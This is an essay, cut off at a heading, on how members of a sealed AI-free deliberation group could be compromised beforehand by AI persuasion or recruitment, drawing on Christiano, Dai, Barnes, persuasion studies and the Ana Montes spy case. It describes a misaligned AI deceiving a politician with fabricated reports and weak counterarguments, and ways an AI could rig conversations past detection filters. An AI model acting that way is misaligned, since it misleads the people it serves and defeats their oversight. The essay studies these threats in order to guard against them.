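# How members of an AI-free deliberation group can be compromised before it is sealed

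## Why a sealed group depends on its members' past

An AI-free group is a body of people who deliberate without any contact with AI systems, so that others can trust the conclusions as the members' own. The idea comes from writing on AI risk. Someone chooses a dozen or so people, seals the group by cutting off its contact with AI systems and the outside world, and gives it a question to consider. Everyone else goes on working with AI. If the group reaches a different conclusion from everyone else, the disagreement is a useful warning, while agreement carries some weight because AI did not produce both conclusions. The difficulty is that members bring with them the beliefs and loyalties they already have when the group is sealed.

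### What the group is for

Suppose a government has to decide whether to hand the defence of its computer networks to a new AI system. The officials will read reports, ask advisers and weigh objections. AI systems will probably have summarised the reports, helped the advisers draft their advice and suggested which objections deserve attention. This does no harm if the AI systems are honest. But an AI system may be misaligned, meaning that it pursues goals its developers did not intend. It may also serve an interested party (a company, state, faction or other AI system that gains if the officials reach a particular conclusion). The officials cannot find out whether the AI systems are honest by relying on material that those systems helped to prepare.

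An essay from early 2026, *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations*, describes such a case. An AI system sets out to convince a busy politician that a longtime adviser is secretly working against them. The chief of staff remarks that the adviser has been absent lately. An AI-fabricated think tank report has graphs that make the adviser's foreign policy record look bad. Emails from constituents, some real and some synthetic, demand action on the issue the adviser said to ignore. When the politician asks for evidence on the other side, the AI system gives the weakest counterarguments it has. The politician seems to have several sources, but nearly all of them lead back to the same AI. The politician also has reason to trust it, because the last time they ignored its advice, on an infrastructure bill, the state paid $40 million for emergency repairs.

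On this account, a person accepts a false claim from an AI system because they have good reasons to trust the system on almost everything and the claim looks like all the true ones. The usual picture of persuasion, a salesman pressing a reluctant customer, is therefore misleading. Someone who doubts every claim works more slowly and may lose to less suspicious rivals. An AI-free group would avoid part of this problem, since only a few people would have to accept the disadvantages of working without AI, and only on the questions where an outside check matters most.

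The story assumes an AI system that is already trying to deceive, and a government with no safeguards. People disagree about how close present systems come to that. *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans* (Gausen, 2025), a summary for the UK's AI Security Institute of experiments with nearly 100,000 participants, suggests that AI systems can already influence people. But *Reviewing the evidence on psychological manipulation by bots* considers the "hyper-persuasion" of individuals unlikely to be a serious threat at present, and suggests that people who want to reduce AI risk have better things to work on.

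That objection is weaker here than it first seems, because the case for an AI-free group does not depend on an AI system being able to talk anyone into anything. A slight bias is enough to spoil a check if every adviser in the building shares it. The same review also calls for more research on long-term influence and dependency, and slow effects like these are the kind a person would carry into a sealed group.

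### Where the idea comes from

Most of the ideas behind an AI-free group come from three pieces of writing from 2021. None of them describes a design for such a group, who its members would be, or how they would be chosen.

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed separating deliberation from competition. By deliberation he meant people working out what they want, learning about the world and settling their disagreements, and by competition he meant making money, running political campaigns, buying advertisements and fighting wars. He worried that AI would speed up competition until competition decided what people believe. He preferred to have AI systems do the competing and keep their owners safe while the people deliberate in a space that competition does not reach. The alternative, pausing competition while people think, would be hard for rivals who do not trust each other.

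He immediately saw a limit to this. Two people who compete for years before they deliberate will have changed by then, so the separation is never complete. He was also unsure how people who had deliberated apart could trust each other when they met again, since one of them might have turned hostile. He suggested some "exotic" answers, including that they share details of their histories, or that each joins a new community whose origins the other can trust. Both are early versions of ideas about choosing members by their past, though he gave them only a sentence.

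Christiano wrote a story about a future in which most people never meet hostile AI-made content. Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for his work on cryptography and cryptocurrency, asked how they could avoid it without retreating into an "info bubble" with trusted AIs and humans and blocking all outside communication. Christiano replied that he had no short answer. He expected a mixture of automated screening, legal liability and deposits that senders would forfeit for harmful messages, and he compared the situation to bullets, which people mostly avoid without living in a sealed room. The two then argued over how to recognise a person whom an AI system had already compromised. The topics of a June 2026 podcast interview with Dai, Forethought's *Could AI help solve philosophy*, include how much to worry about AI superpersuasion.

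Beth Barnes, who later founded the AI evaluation organisation METR, wrote the fullest early treatment of AI persuasion, drawing heavily on ideas from the researcher Carl Shulman. She described two levels of ability. In the test for "highly competent" persuasion, a person is warned that the AI system may lie and show them fake videos, then talks to it for as long as they like. The system passes if, about half the time, the person ends up trusting it above other sources for at least the next few days. "Moderately competent" persuasion is slower. In one version, an AI companion comes to influence a person's opinions over several months, about as much as a charismatic, opinionated partner would. In another, an assistant proves reliable on daily matters that the person can check, so they start to consult it on matters they can't check.

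Barnes doubted that short conversations with an untrusted party could easily change what people do in important matters, since evolution should have weeded out anyone so easy to exploit. She thought the scarce resource in persuasion was personal time, which AI systems can supply without limit. If she is right, most of the influence that matters builds up over months and years of ordinary use, and sealing the group comes too late to prevent it. But she estimated the danger at only perhaps a tenth the size of more standard alignment failures, which was still large enough to justify work on it if that work proved tractable.

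In her essay, she presents isolation mostly as a harm. She feared that people would shut themselves and their children off from other views so that no rival's AI could manipulate them, and that society would break up into groups unable to reason together. A sealed group has the same weakness on a small scale, because shutting out manipulation also shields any mistake already in the group from outside correction.

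All three writers also include AI systems. Christiano's deliberators have AI guardians, Dai's bubble contains trusted AIs, and Barnes hoped for AI systems trained to be truthful. The AI-free version excludes AI systems to avoid a circular problem that the other versions must solve. Before the group can admit a trusted AI system, someone must establish that it deserves trust, and that may be the question the group exists to answer.

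### The argument that independence rests on selection

The argument has four premises.

1. The group is useful only if its judgement is independent of AI systems and interested parties.
2. Sealing blocks influence from a certain date onwards, and does nothing about influence before it.
3. The members formed their beliefs, loyalties and habits of thought before that date.
4. Nothing that happens inside the sealed group reliably removes what the members brought in.

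If all four hold, the group's independence rests on selection, that is, on who the members are.

The first premise concerns a group's usefulness as a check. Independence does not make a group right, since twelve people free of all AI influence can still reason badly. Strictly, the group has to be independent, rather than every member, and it might reach a sound conclusion with one or two compromised members. But the number it can tolerate is separate from the number it actually gets, which again depends on selection.

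The second premise takes for granted that the seal holds. A smuggled phone would be a different problem, and a more familiar one.

The third premise is hard to deny for adults, and it becomes harder to deny as AI use spreads. Even a candidate who has never used a chatbot may have spent years reading chatbot output. The 2026 essay on persuasive AI points out that people who try to stay independent will find it increasingly hard to tell whether AI wrote the web page, staff memo or video in front of them.

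Contamination is influence from before the group is sealed that biases a member's judgement towards a conclusion for reasons unrelated to whether it is correct. It takes different forms. A recruited member knowingly serves an interested party. A persuaded member sincerely holds a conclusion that an AI system or an interested party argued them into. A shaped member has habits of judgement that developed through long AI use, without any single act of persuasion.

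The fourth premise is the most open to challenge, because members might shed earlier influence once the group is sealed. They would have time, company and no AI system to consult. An argument that seemed brilliant in conversation with an AI assistant might seem weak after a month of discussion with eleven sceptical people. If members did shed that influence, a careless choice of members would matter much less.

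Christiano and Dai disagreed over a larger version of this hope. Dai guessed that humanity would lose more than half of its potential future value through failures to deliberate well, including cases where people are talked into bad ideas and never recover. Christiano guessed that it would lose about 10 per cent from failures that the wisest people alive could avoid, and a further 10 per cent from harder ones. Dai took this to mean that Christiano expected almost everyone to "snap out of" bad ideas eventually, and asked what mechanism would cause this. He mentioned people close to him who had become certain that the 2020 American election was stolen, and whom he had been unable to persuade otherwise. Christiano saw little evidence that such backsliding is permanent.

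These guesses are about all of humanity over a very long future, and they apply poorly to twelve people with a deadline. In the same discussion, Christiano said he had been imagining deliberation lasting ten years or more, perhaps a generation, but a group that has to answer before a government acts may have a few months.

Members would shed earlier influence in that time only if it fades once the AI system stops renewing it. Emotional reliance on an AI companion might fade that way, but a chain of reasoning that a member can repeat from memory and now regards as their own seems much less likely to. The members would also need something to check their views against, such as documents of known origin or colleagues who formed their views in a different way. If six of the twelve members took the same conclusion from the same AI system, each of them would hear five others confirm it and might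 reasonably count that as evidence.

Members would also have to want the correction, and recruited members would not. Shaped members may want it but be unable to make it, because they would have to find the fault using the judgement that AI use has altered.

Sealing may even make correction harder. Christiano conceded that competition corrects errors in deliberation to some degree, because people with badly mistaken beliefs tend to lose to people with better ones. A sealed group gets no such feedback, because it cannot try out its conclusion and see whether it fails.

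Even if some persuaded members do recover, people outside would have no good way of knowing. They set up the group because they lacked a trustworthy answer of their own, so they cannot check its answer to see whether those members recovered. They can only examine who went in. The hope of recovery is therefore a reason to give members plenty of time and good documents, but it does not justify choosing them less carefully.

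### Twelve members from a pool of 1,000

In an invented example, the organisers choose 12 members from a candidate pool of 1,000 people. Of the 1,000, 5 are recruited, and another 200 have been persuaded on the question at issue. The numbers do not come from any survey or espionage case, and a real pool could be much better or much worse.

If the organisers draw the 12 by lot, they should expect 12 × 5/1,000 = 0.06 recruited members and 12 × 200/1,000 = 2.4 persuaded ones. The chance that the draw misses all 200 persuaded candidates is

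(800/1,000) × (799/999) × … × (789/989) ≈ 0.07,

so about 93 draws in 100 put at least one persuaded member in the group. The same sum for the five recruited candidates gives a chance of about 6 in 100 that at least one gets in. A draw free of both kinds happens roughly one time in sixteen.

To beat those odds, the organisers have to tell candidates apart. They can vet candidates one by one through background checks, interviews and tests. They can ask for an exposure history, a record of which AI systems a person has used, how much, on what subjects, and what answers they got. Or they can recruit from a low-exposure population, whose members have used AI systems little or not at all.

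The example gives no figure for shaped candidates because shaping comes in degrees and might touch nearly everyone in a population that uses AI every day, so any single number would depend on an arbitrary cut-off. The figure of 200 counts only people persuaded on the question that the group will face. Someone whom an AI system argued into a view on trade policy may still be sound on whether to trust a new AI system with a country's networks. A different question would therefore give a different count from the same 1,000 people, and an interested party who learns the question early can raise that count before selection begins.

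## What counts as contamination and what is ordinary learning

The invented example counted 200 persuaded candidates among 1,000, but no one can tell a persuaded person from one who has simply learned something. People change their minds after talking to AI systems every day, often for good reasons. If the organisers treat every such change as contamination, they will turn away some of the best-informed candidates. If they ignore all of them, their screening will keep out contaminated candidates no better than random selection would.

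### Exposure, effect and contamination

A person is exposed when they encounter an influence, for example by using a chatbot or working for a company with a stake in the question. The exposure has an effect if it changes what the person believes. The effect is contamination only if the belief changed for reasons that had nothing to do with whether it is true.

Exposure often has no effect. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) recruited 4,088 Americans and assigned three quarters of them to discuss a policy topic with one of six AI models. The rest talked to a model about travel. Fewer than half of those who discussed policy, about 44 per cent, said that the conversation had changed their views. These self-reports are only a rough guide. On a scale from 0 to 10, the average answer moved by 0.94 points on American politics and 1.30 on AI policy, though some of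 that is noise, since people who answer a question twice seldom give the same number.

AI's effect on a candidate can also be harmless. Suppose a candidate believes that a bill would ban all automated network defence. An AI assistant points her to a clause that exempts hospitals, she reads the clause in the official text, and she changes her mind. Although AI caused the change, a good librarian would have changed her mind too by showing her the same clause.

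As a rough test, an influence counts as contamination if it would have pushed the person toward the same conclusion even if that conclusion had been wrong. An assistant that persuades someone by showing her an exemption in a bill couldn't have done so if the exemption weren't there, but a lobbyist who wins her over with dinners and flattery could have done so whatever the bill contained. By this test, a contaminated belief can still be true, because the lobbyist may happen to be right, and an uncontaminated belief can be false, as when someone trusts a careful atlas that has gone out of date.

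The philosopher Katia Vavova (2016) discusses a closely related idea in *Irrelevant Influences*. She defines an irrelevant influence on a belief as a factor that has influenced the belief but does not bear on its truth. Whether a factor is irrelevant depends on the person and the belief. Elise's being born in San Francisco may have shaped her views on gay rights without bearing on whether they are right, but it bears directly on what someone else should believe about where she was born.

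People's beliefs are often shaped by influences that have no bearing on whether those beliefs are true. The philosopher G. A. Cohen chose Oxford over Harvard for graduate school in 1961. He later noticed that Oxford graduates of his generation tended to accept a distinction in the philosophy of language, while Harvard graduates who knew the same arguments tended to reject it. He suspected that he accepted it because he had gone to Oxford, which disturbed him. But if every belief with this kind of history were irrational, hardly anyone would be entitled to a view on politics or religion, and no candidate could sit in an AI-free group.

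Vavova argues that an irrelevant influence should worry people only when it gives them good independent reason to think they are mistaken. In her main example, a volunteer watches a short video, reads some data on pet therapy, and becomes convinced that it works. The experimenters then tell her that hidden cues in the video primed half the volunteers to read the data that way, but they won't say which half. She can't reasonably answer, "Pet therapy does work, and I believe that it does, so luckily I wasn't primed," because that reply assumes the belief in doubt. She should lower her confidence because there is a 50 per cent chance that the cues distorted her reading of the data.

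Organisers need the same independence when they judge candidates. Their grounds for rejecting someone need to hold whichever view turns out to be right. If they reject people for holding a view they think is wrong, they assume the answer they set up the group to find.

Read literally, the definition of contamination also covers upbringing, religion and graduate school. That seems correct, but these influences should worry the organisers less than AI does. Twelve people with different upbringings have different biases, and discussion may reveal some of those differences, but twelve people who consulted the same AI system may all be biased in the same direction.

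### How Dai and Christiano argued over the compromised speaker

Dai and Christiano's 2021 argument about compromised people depended on whether anyone could draw this line in practice. Christiano expected automated screening to tell recipients what effect the sender of a message intended. Dai asked how this could work against a patient attacker. Suppose Dai told his own AI system to talk to Christiano in Dai's name, perhaps for years, so that Christiano would end up believing some ideology and spreading it to his friends, and to do this without raising any alarm. To Christiano, this would look like an ordinary friendship with a lot of talk about morality.

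Dai then tried to design the filter himself. Christiano's AI might keep a model of what an uncompromised Dai would naturally say, and treat anything far outside it as a sign that someone had manipulated him. But people change their minds without any attack, so the model would have to predict honest changes too. If Dai reached an unexpected conclusion through his own thinking, his AI might warn him that Christiano's AI would flag it as a sign of manipulation and could block him. People would learn to say only what the filters predicted, and moral progress would depend more on the filters than on anyone's thinking. If the early models were poor, nobody could safely help improve them, because an honest proposal to change the model would look like part of an attack.

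Christiano replied that he would look at the effects of what someone says rather than try to work out whether the speaker is malicious or compromised. In his view, recognising a manipulative message takes about as much skill as writing one. If an attacker generates many messages and picks the one most likely to mislead Christiano, a defender of equal ability can make the same forecast and see the danger. The defender then explains the error if the message leads to a false inference, or helps him stick to his policy on threats if it contains a threat.

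Dai had a subtler attack in mind, in which an AI imitates a normal philosophical conversation but optimises it to lead to one conclusion. The conversation might well contain a false philosophical claim, but neither Christiano nor his AI could detect the error, because nobody knows which kinds of reasoning reliably lead to truth in philosophy.

Christiano then realised that he had misunderstood Dai. He had been thinking of attacks on people going about their daily lives, while Dai was thinking of people trying to answer hard questions together, some of whom might be saboteurs. Christiano started with a simple case. Let X be the judgement a person would reach after ideal deliberation, and X′ the judgement they reach in practice. Their AI observes X′ and forms its best estimate of X, which is X″. An attacker sends a message M to distort X′, hoping to change X″ too.

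Christiano claimed that if the defending AI knows everything the attacker knows, the attacker cannot expect to push X″ in any chosen direction. He left out the derivation, but it follows from a basic rule of probability. Call the shared knowledge K. The best estimate is the expected value of X given everything the AI has seen:

X″ = E[X | K, M, X′]

Averaged over the values that X′ might take, this comes back to the estimate that the AI had before it saw X′:

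E[X″ | K, M] = E[X | K, M]

If the attacker could foresee that X′ would raise the estimate, the defender could too, and would already have raised the estimate. M makes no difference by itself either, because a defender who knows what the attacker knows can predict which message the attacker will choose.

Suppose the judgement is a score from 0 to 10 and M reliably adds 2 points. Someone who would have said 5 now says 7, and the AI subtracts 2. If M instead moves everyone's score to 10, their answers carry no information about X, and the AI ignores them. Christiano also made this point, arguing that when a message moves X′ in a direction the attacker can predict, the defender knows that X′ has become less informative about X.

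In the second example the person's judgement is lost, although the AI's estimate is safe. The argument is therefore of limited use for an AI-free group, which has no X″. The group's output is X′, the judgement that actual people reach, and no AI corrects it.

Christiano himself listed several complications. Nobody has defined the ideal deliberation that produces X. For an AI, deferring to a person is quite different from treating that person's opinion as evidence. Other people's behaviour is also evidence about X, so an attacker who knows more about those people than the defender does has an advantage.

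Christiano took the last of these to be Dai's real concern and considered another attack to address it. The attacker samples several things that a human might plausibly say and sends whichever most favours the desired conclusion. Each message looks natural, but the small errors add up. Christiano thought that the defender would not know at first whether this was chance or manipulation, but would notice after a few rounds that the errors kept favouring the same conclusion. He admitted that this came close to the filter Dai had described, although his version would object to the bad reasoning without having to label the speaker corrupt. The defender may still be unable to tell a rigged conversation from an honest one in which the arguments really do favour that conclusion, because it never sees the messages that the attacker discarded. Christiano thought this could happen only when the right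 answer depends on things that other humans know and you and your AI don't, or when you want to defer to a process that involves other humans.

An AI-free group is a process of that kind. Christiano's method also needs the messages and a defender as capable as the attacker, and the organisers will usually have neither. They meet the candidate months or years after the conversations, and the candidate is all they can examine. Dai's filter also examined only the speaker, so his warning applies to them. A panel that rejects everyone whose views have shifted in a surprising direction will fill the group with people who never change their minds and so deliberate badly.

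### Three ways to define manipulation

An agreed definition of manipulation would help. In the discussion of Christiano's *Decoupling deliberation from competition* (2021), Dai complained that approximately nobody was working on one. According to Christiano's essay, part of the difficulty is that people have to talk to each other to deliberate, and the same conversations give them a chance to manipulate each other. Philosophers have since written a good deal about manipulation without agreeing on a definition, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised March 2026) shows.

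Some definitions identify manipulation by its method. In a popular one, manipulation is hidden influence, which works because the target doesn't notice it. This covers subliminal cues, as well as a surgeon who wins consent by quoting a 90 per cent survival rate instead of a 10 per cent death rate. But it leaves out nagging and peer pressure, which are hard to miss and which most people call manipulative. Widening the definition to every non-rational influence would include too much, such as wearing a good suit to an interview and graphic warnings about smoking.

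AI systems can also mislead people using only accurate facts. In *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics*, Jones and Bergen (2024) distinguish rational persuasion, which uses open and checkable argument, from manipulation, which covertly exploits weaknesses in how people decide. They concede that there may be no sharp boundary between the two, and give the selective use of facts as an example. A candidate may have checked every statement an AI made and found them all true without learning what it left out.

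Other definitions focus on the influencer's aim. The philosopher Robert Noggle holds that a manipulator tries to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the standards the manipulator thinks they should meet. On this view, Iago manipulates Othello because he tries to make him feel a jealousy that Iago knows is baseless. Werner (2024), in *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation*, considers Noggle's account the most significant recent effort to clarify the concept. *Interpersonal Manipulation* says this kind of view avoids counterexamples that severely undermined its rivals, but rejects it.

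A test of aims has two weaknesses as a way to select members. First, researchers disagree about whether AI systems have intentions. Jones and Bergen point out that a model may produce persuasive text because its training data contained examples, because training rewarded persuasion, or because a user asked for it. Second, even if everyone agreed that AI systems have aims, an influence can distort judgement without anyone intending it. Christiano's earlier essay *What failure looks like* contrasts persuading a person with helping that person work out what is true. Trial and error can find what gets Bob to vote for Alice, because votes are easy to count, but not what helps him decide whether he should. A company that trains its chatbot on user approval may sincerely want to inform people and still produce a system that mostly agrees with them.

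The remaining approach is to ask the person who changed whether they would endorse the change if they were fully informed about it. Jones and Bergen say that someone persuaded by reason understands how and why their belief changed and accepts it as their own, while someone manipulated looks back and feels "played". This approach comes closest to what the organisers care about, because it concerns the member rather than a machine's motives.

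But people are poor judges of what has changed their minds. Participants studied by Hewitt and colleagues rated DeepSeek V3.1 as accurate, compelling and enjoyable, and rated GPT-5 clearly lower on most of these measures, but the two models shifted opinions by similar amounts. The words "fully informed" are also a problem. If being fully informed includes knowing the right answer to the group's question, nobody can run the test. If it doesn't, the candidate has to assess the change using judgement that the influence may have impaired.

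The organisers could still use a weaker version, in which they tell a candidate where a belief seems to have come from and ask what supports it apart from that source. *When and Why People Deem Explanations “Debunking”* gives the example of someone who thinks sunlight is extremely dangerous, then learns that they have a virus that makes its hosts think so. The belief would fail this test if the virus was their only basis for it, but they could still cite any medical research they had read before they caught the virus.

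None of the three definitions matches contamination, but each covers some of the evidence for it. If the method was hidden, an interested party was behind the conversation, or the candidate can't defend the view without repeating the AI's argument, it is more likely that the influence would have pushed the candidate the same way even if the conclusion had been wrong.

### Human deliberation as a yardstick

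Hewitt and colleagues judge AI influence without these definitions, by comparing it with a process that many people already accept, the deliberative poll developed by the political scientist James Fishkin. Organisers poll a random, representative sample of citizens, give them balanced briefing materials, have them discuss the issues in small groups and question competing experts, and then poll them again. If conversations with an AI system move opinion in the same direction as deliberation does, that is some reason to think the influence is benign. People who disagree about which way opinion should move can still agree that the process was fair.

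One study took 65 policy proposals from four American deliberative polls held between 2019 and 2023, and compared the average shift in opinion on each proposal in the polls with the shift after a conversation with an AI model. The shifts tended to go in the same direction, both on American politics (p = 0.02) and on policy for AI chatbots (p = 0.01). This pattern did not appear among participants who had only talked about travel, so it came from discussing the topic and not just from using a chatbot.

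In the deliberative polls, people's answers moved closer together, and the gap between Democrats and Republicans shrank by 0.31 points. But after the AI conversations, answers spread slightly further apart, although the difference from the travel group was not statistically significant (p = 0.07), and the partisan gap barely changed. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that the models' replies may have matched what people wanted to hear more than human opponents' replies would, but did not test this.

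The result is mildly reassuring about ordinary chatbots, but less reassuring about the danger that an AI-free group guards against. The researchers asked the models to act as discussion partners and did not tell them to push a view. A system that was trying to deceive might behave well in a test like this and try to sway people only on the question that mattered. The six models also influenced people in much the same way, so comparing them would reveal little about a bias they share.

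Hewitt and colleagues acknowledge several limits. Experts have to choose what goes into the briefing materials, and no choice is neutral. All the participants were American. Old polls become outdated, which is why the researchers left out immigration. An AI system might also give someone better information than a deliberative poll would, and a comparison with the poll would then make the improvement look like a fault.

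For choosing members, the method's larger limitation is that it compares averages. It could show that a particular model pushes thousands of users towards, say, handing network defence to AI, when human deliberation pushes people the other way. Organisers would then know which exposures to worry about, but not whether a particular candidate had changed their mind for good reasons. The human baseline may also become less reliable over time, because people who join a deliberative poll in 2026 may have already discussed the issues with AI systems. Older polls may therefore become more valuable as reference points, even as their questions go out of date.

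### Four hard cases

A man believed for years that a government faked a terrorist attack, until an AI system talked him out of it. Experiments have found that such conversations can work, and Jones and Bergen report that the experimenters attribute this partly to the models' knowledge of obscure versions of each theory. The change in his belief was learning if the AI answered his particular claims with evidence he could check, and could not have produced such evidence for the opposite conclusion. The truth of his new belief is not enough to show that he learned, because a skilled persuader might have moved him just as far in the wrong direction. The organisers should also ask whether he decided that the AI is wiser than he is and should be believed on other matters too. That trust could contaminate his judgement about whether to rely on AI, even though his view of the attack has improved.

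Suppose an engineer has a sound view on AI network defence that she reached with an AI assistant's help. The assistant found papers for her, explained the technical parts and criticised her drafts. The organisers don't yet know whether her view is sound, so they can't clear her on that ground. They can ask whether she read the papers herself, whether she looked for opposing papers without the assistant, and whether the assistant's maker sells network defence. If she passes on all three, she is uncontaminated, but the group still has to be careful about how much weight it gives to her agreement with an AI system. If she learned a conclusion from the system, their agreement on it is weaker evidence than agreement between two independent sources. A group made up entirely of such people could reason honestly and still be a weak check.

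The third candidate spent five years at an AI company and shares its view that its systems are safe to deploy. His situation resembles Cohen's. Cohen regarded Oxford and Harvard as equally good places to learn philosophy, so the split in their graduates' opinions suggested to Vavova that something other than the arguments had influenced them. The candidate, however, may have seen test results that outsiders never see. Those results are evidence about whether the systems are safe, unlike his salary, his shares and his friendships with colleagues. The organisers could compare him with people who had similar access but different employers. If safety researchers at rival companies saw much the same evidence, and each thinks their own employer's systems are the safe ones, the employer probably explains their views more than the evidence does. He may also have held this view before he applied,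 in which case the job may have had no effect on it.

The last candidate has never used a chatbot and rejects anything that comes from AI. She got this view from an advertising campaign that claimed AI systems always lie and was paid for by an industry that AI threatens. She is contaminated, although a panel looking for AI influence might welcome her. The campaign would have run whether or not AI systems were honest, and she would reject a true statement as quickly as a false one. An AI system could even get her to oppose a plan by recommending it. Someone who refuses to rely on AI because she has watched it make serious mistakes is in a different position, since her distrust depends on how the systems behave. The same is true of someone who accepts the group's rule against consulting AI but would still believe an AI-written proof after checking each step herself.

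## Members recruited before selection, including sleeper agents

If the organisers asked, the four people in those cases would each explain what they believe and roughly how they came to believe it. A recruited member would lie or leave out the recruitment.

A recruited member knows that they are acting for someone outside the group and intends to do so when the group deliberates. A persuaded member meets neither condition, however stubbornly they defend a conclusion. A man who draws a pension from the company that built the system knows about the tie, and the organisers should ask him about it, but he isn't recruited unless he intends to use his vote to help the company. Someone who has promised to help a consultant without knowing that the consultant works for a foreign state is a harder case. He is wrong about whom he serves, but he has still promised his vote, so it seems right to count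 him as recruited.

Recruited members may sincerely believe the conclusion they came to defend. But if the arguments change their minds, they may keep that to themselves and still vote as promised.

A sleeper agent is a recruited member who behaves normally until a chosen moment or question. If the group has only one question, that moment may be the final vote. If the group sits for years and takes many questions, a sleeper could answer nineteen of them carefully and honestly, then serve the interested party on the twentieth. By then, the honest answers would have given the other members good reason to trust the sleeper.

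### What sealing stops and what it leaves

A member recruited before selection already knows what outcome to pursue and needs no further messages once the AI-free group is sealed, so even a perfect seal would have nothing to intercept. The member works by arguing and voting, and the organisers themselves carry the result to the government. An ordinary spy has to keep getting stolen information out, and each delivery gives someone a chance to notice.

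Once the group is sealed, the agent gets no new instructions, so the old ones can go out of date. Suppose a company plants a member to speak up for its network defence system, and the organisers then ask the group to compare three rival systems, or to decide whether any AI system should have the job. The agent has to guess what the company would want. Organisers can make this harder by waiting until after the seal to settle the exact wording of the question. That works better against an agent with a narrow order than against one with a general loyalty to a state or company, who can work out what would help it whatever the question is.

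Payment stops too, although the interested party may have paid in advance or promised money for afterwards. Nobody reassures the agent that the cause is still worth it, and the agent spends every day with eleven people who treat them as a colleague. Some agents might confess under that strain or quietly give up.

### Ana Montes

Ana Montes, the leading Cuba analyst at the US Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), was a Cuban agent for about sixteen years. The US Department of Defense Office of Inspector General's *Review of the Actions Taken to Deter, Detect and Investigate the Espionage* (2005) drew on more than 250,000 pages of documents, interviews with 78 current and former officials, and an interview with Montes.

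Cuban intelligence recruited Ana Montes in late 1984. She was a paralegal at the Department of Justice who had been studying Latin America at Johns Hopkins University, and US policy in Nicaragua outraged her. She applied to the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) in June 1985 and started there that September. During her plea negotiations, her lawyer told prosecutors that the Cubans had chosen the DIA and helped her apply, but Montes always insisted that applying there was her own idea.

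The FBI investigated Ana Montes's background in 1980 for her Justice Department job and found nothing against her. There was probably nothing to find, since the Cubans did not approach her until 1984. When a DIA investigator questioned her loyalty in 1986, she answered, correctly, that she had a right to criticise her government's policies. In 1991 she admitted that she had misreported an incident from her past when she applied. The reviewers had some doubts about her honesty but renewed her clearance. She also passed a lie detector test.

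In April 1996 a co-worker reported Montes. Cuba had recently shot down aircraft belonging to Brothers to the Rescue, a Cuban exile group. The co-worker thought Montes had acted oddly during the crisis and might be helping Cuba influence American opinion. A DIA security officer questioned her that November and checked her answers with other officials, who confirmed them. Her next routine reinvestigation raised no concerns, and in 1997 she received one of the highest awards in American intelligence.

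The investigation that exposed Montes began outside these checks. By 1998 the FBI was looking for a Cuban agent in US intelligence who had visited the naval base at Guantanamo Bay, and investigators at first thought the agent probably worked for the CIA. CNN (2016) described how the search led to Montes. Scott Carmichael, the DIA officer who had questioned her in 1996, heard about the search in 2000. He looked up which DIA staff had been at Guantanamo on the relevant dates and saw her name. The FBI also had intelligence that the agent had bought a particular model of computer in Alexandria, Virginia, in 1996, and an FBI agent found the shop's record of the sale to Montes. Agents arrested her on 21 September 2001. They told her that information from a senior Cuban intelligence official implicated her, but the review doesn't make clear where the first lead came from, because the government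 blacked out most of its passages on how investigators identified her.

Every check on Montes herself failed, including one prompted by a colleague's correct suspicion. Investigators found her by starting with facts about an unknown spy and looking for someone who matched them. One counterintelligence official told the reviewers that "the only reason we caught her is because we got lucky."

Organisers of an AI-free group could not count on the same luck. The trip and the computer came to light because Montes spied actively for years, and because the other side had records and people who could give her away. Someone who has only agreed to vote a certain way leaves much less evidence. The organisers' task is easier in one way, because they have only a dozen members to think about, while the DIA had to watch a large staff at work.

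The case also gives some idea of how much an agent would miss outside support once the group is sealed. Montes took no money beyond some expenses, so she would hardly have missed being paid. She also did not depend much on instructions, because by her own account she decided what to pass on. Her first reason for spying lapsed in 1990, when Nicaraguans elected a new president, but she continued because she believed the United States might invade Cuba. She noticed people following her in the week before her arrest, but stayed because she felt unable to abandon those she was helping.

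She did not have to sustain these convictions alone, though. According to the Department of Defense Office of Inspector General, she met her Cuban contacts every two or three weeks from about 1986 until late 1998. Around 1988, when she parted ways with a close friend who was also a Cuban agent, the Cubans made a special effort to assure her that they trusted her. She might have carried on without this support. Someone so committed could probably go a few months without contact easily enough, but might not last ten years.

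### Entering with intent and turning later

Some spies take a job in order to spy, and others take it for ordinary reasons and turn later. Sealing should prevent most members from turning after the group begins, so the risk depends mainly on how often people arrive already intending to spy.

The closest thing to a count comes from a series of studies by a US defence research centre that keeps a database of Americans who spied against their country. *Espionage Against the United States by American Citizens 1947-2001* (Herbig and Wiskoff, 2002) covered 150 people. *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015* (Herbig, 2017) raised the total to 209, partly because some people who had spied much earlier had since become known.

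Herbig's summary figures do not separate those who took a job in order to spy from those who turned afterwards, so the closest substitute is age. Of the 67 people who began spying in 1990 or later, 34 were at least 40 years old when they started, and only 11 were in their twenties. Of the 74 who began in the 1980s, 41 were under 30. Most people who start spying at 45 have already been working for twenty years, so the recent figures suggest that turning after taking a job is more common than taking one in order to spy. They don't prove it, because a 45-year-old can also take a new job in order to spy.

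Montes's case shows that the distinction between entering with intent and turning later can depend on which job is counted. The Cubans recruited her after she had been a government employee for five years, but before she joined the DIA.

Recruitment at any time before an AI-free group is sealed can compromise it, even if it happens late in a member's career. A civil servant who does two decades of honest work, is recruited at 45 and joins the group at 50 arrives already compromised. The late starters in Herbig's figures are therefore more worrying than they first appear. A long and honest career is good evidence of loyalty during the years it covers, but it can't rule out a recent change.

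Other figures suggest that an interested party might not have to search hard for agents or pay them. Among the spies who began in 1990 or later, Herbig found that 60 per cent had volunteered and 40 per cent had been recruited. Family or friends, rather than an intelligence service, had brought in two fifths of the recruits. About 68 per cent of the whole group received no payment. Money was still the most common motive, at 28 per cent, followed by divided loyalties at 22 per cent.

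These are all known cases, and Herbig accepts that others have escaped notice. If the most careful spies are also the hardest to catch, the data leave out the people who would do best in a sealed group. The figures also can't show what share of an ordinary candidate pool would be disloyal, because they leave out the loyal people around the spies. And the cases involve people who passed on information or tried to. Authorities stopped a quarter of the recent group before they had passed on anything, but a sealed member whose only task is to vote would never need to try, and so couldn't be caught at that stage.

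### Three ways into the group

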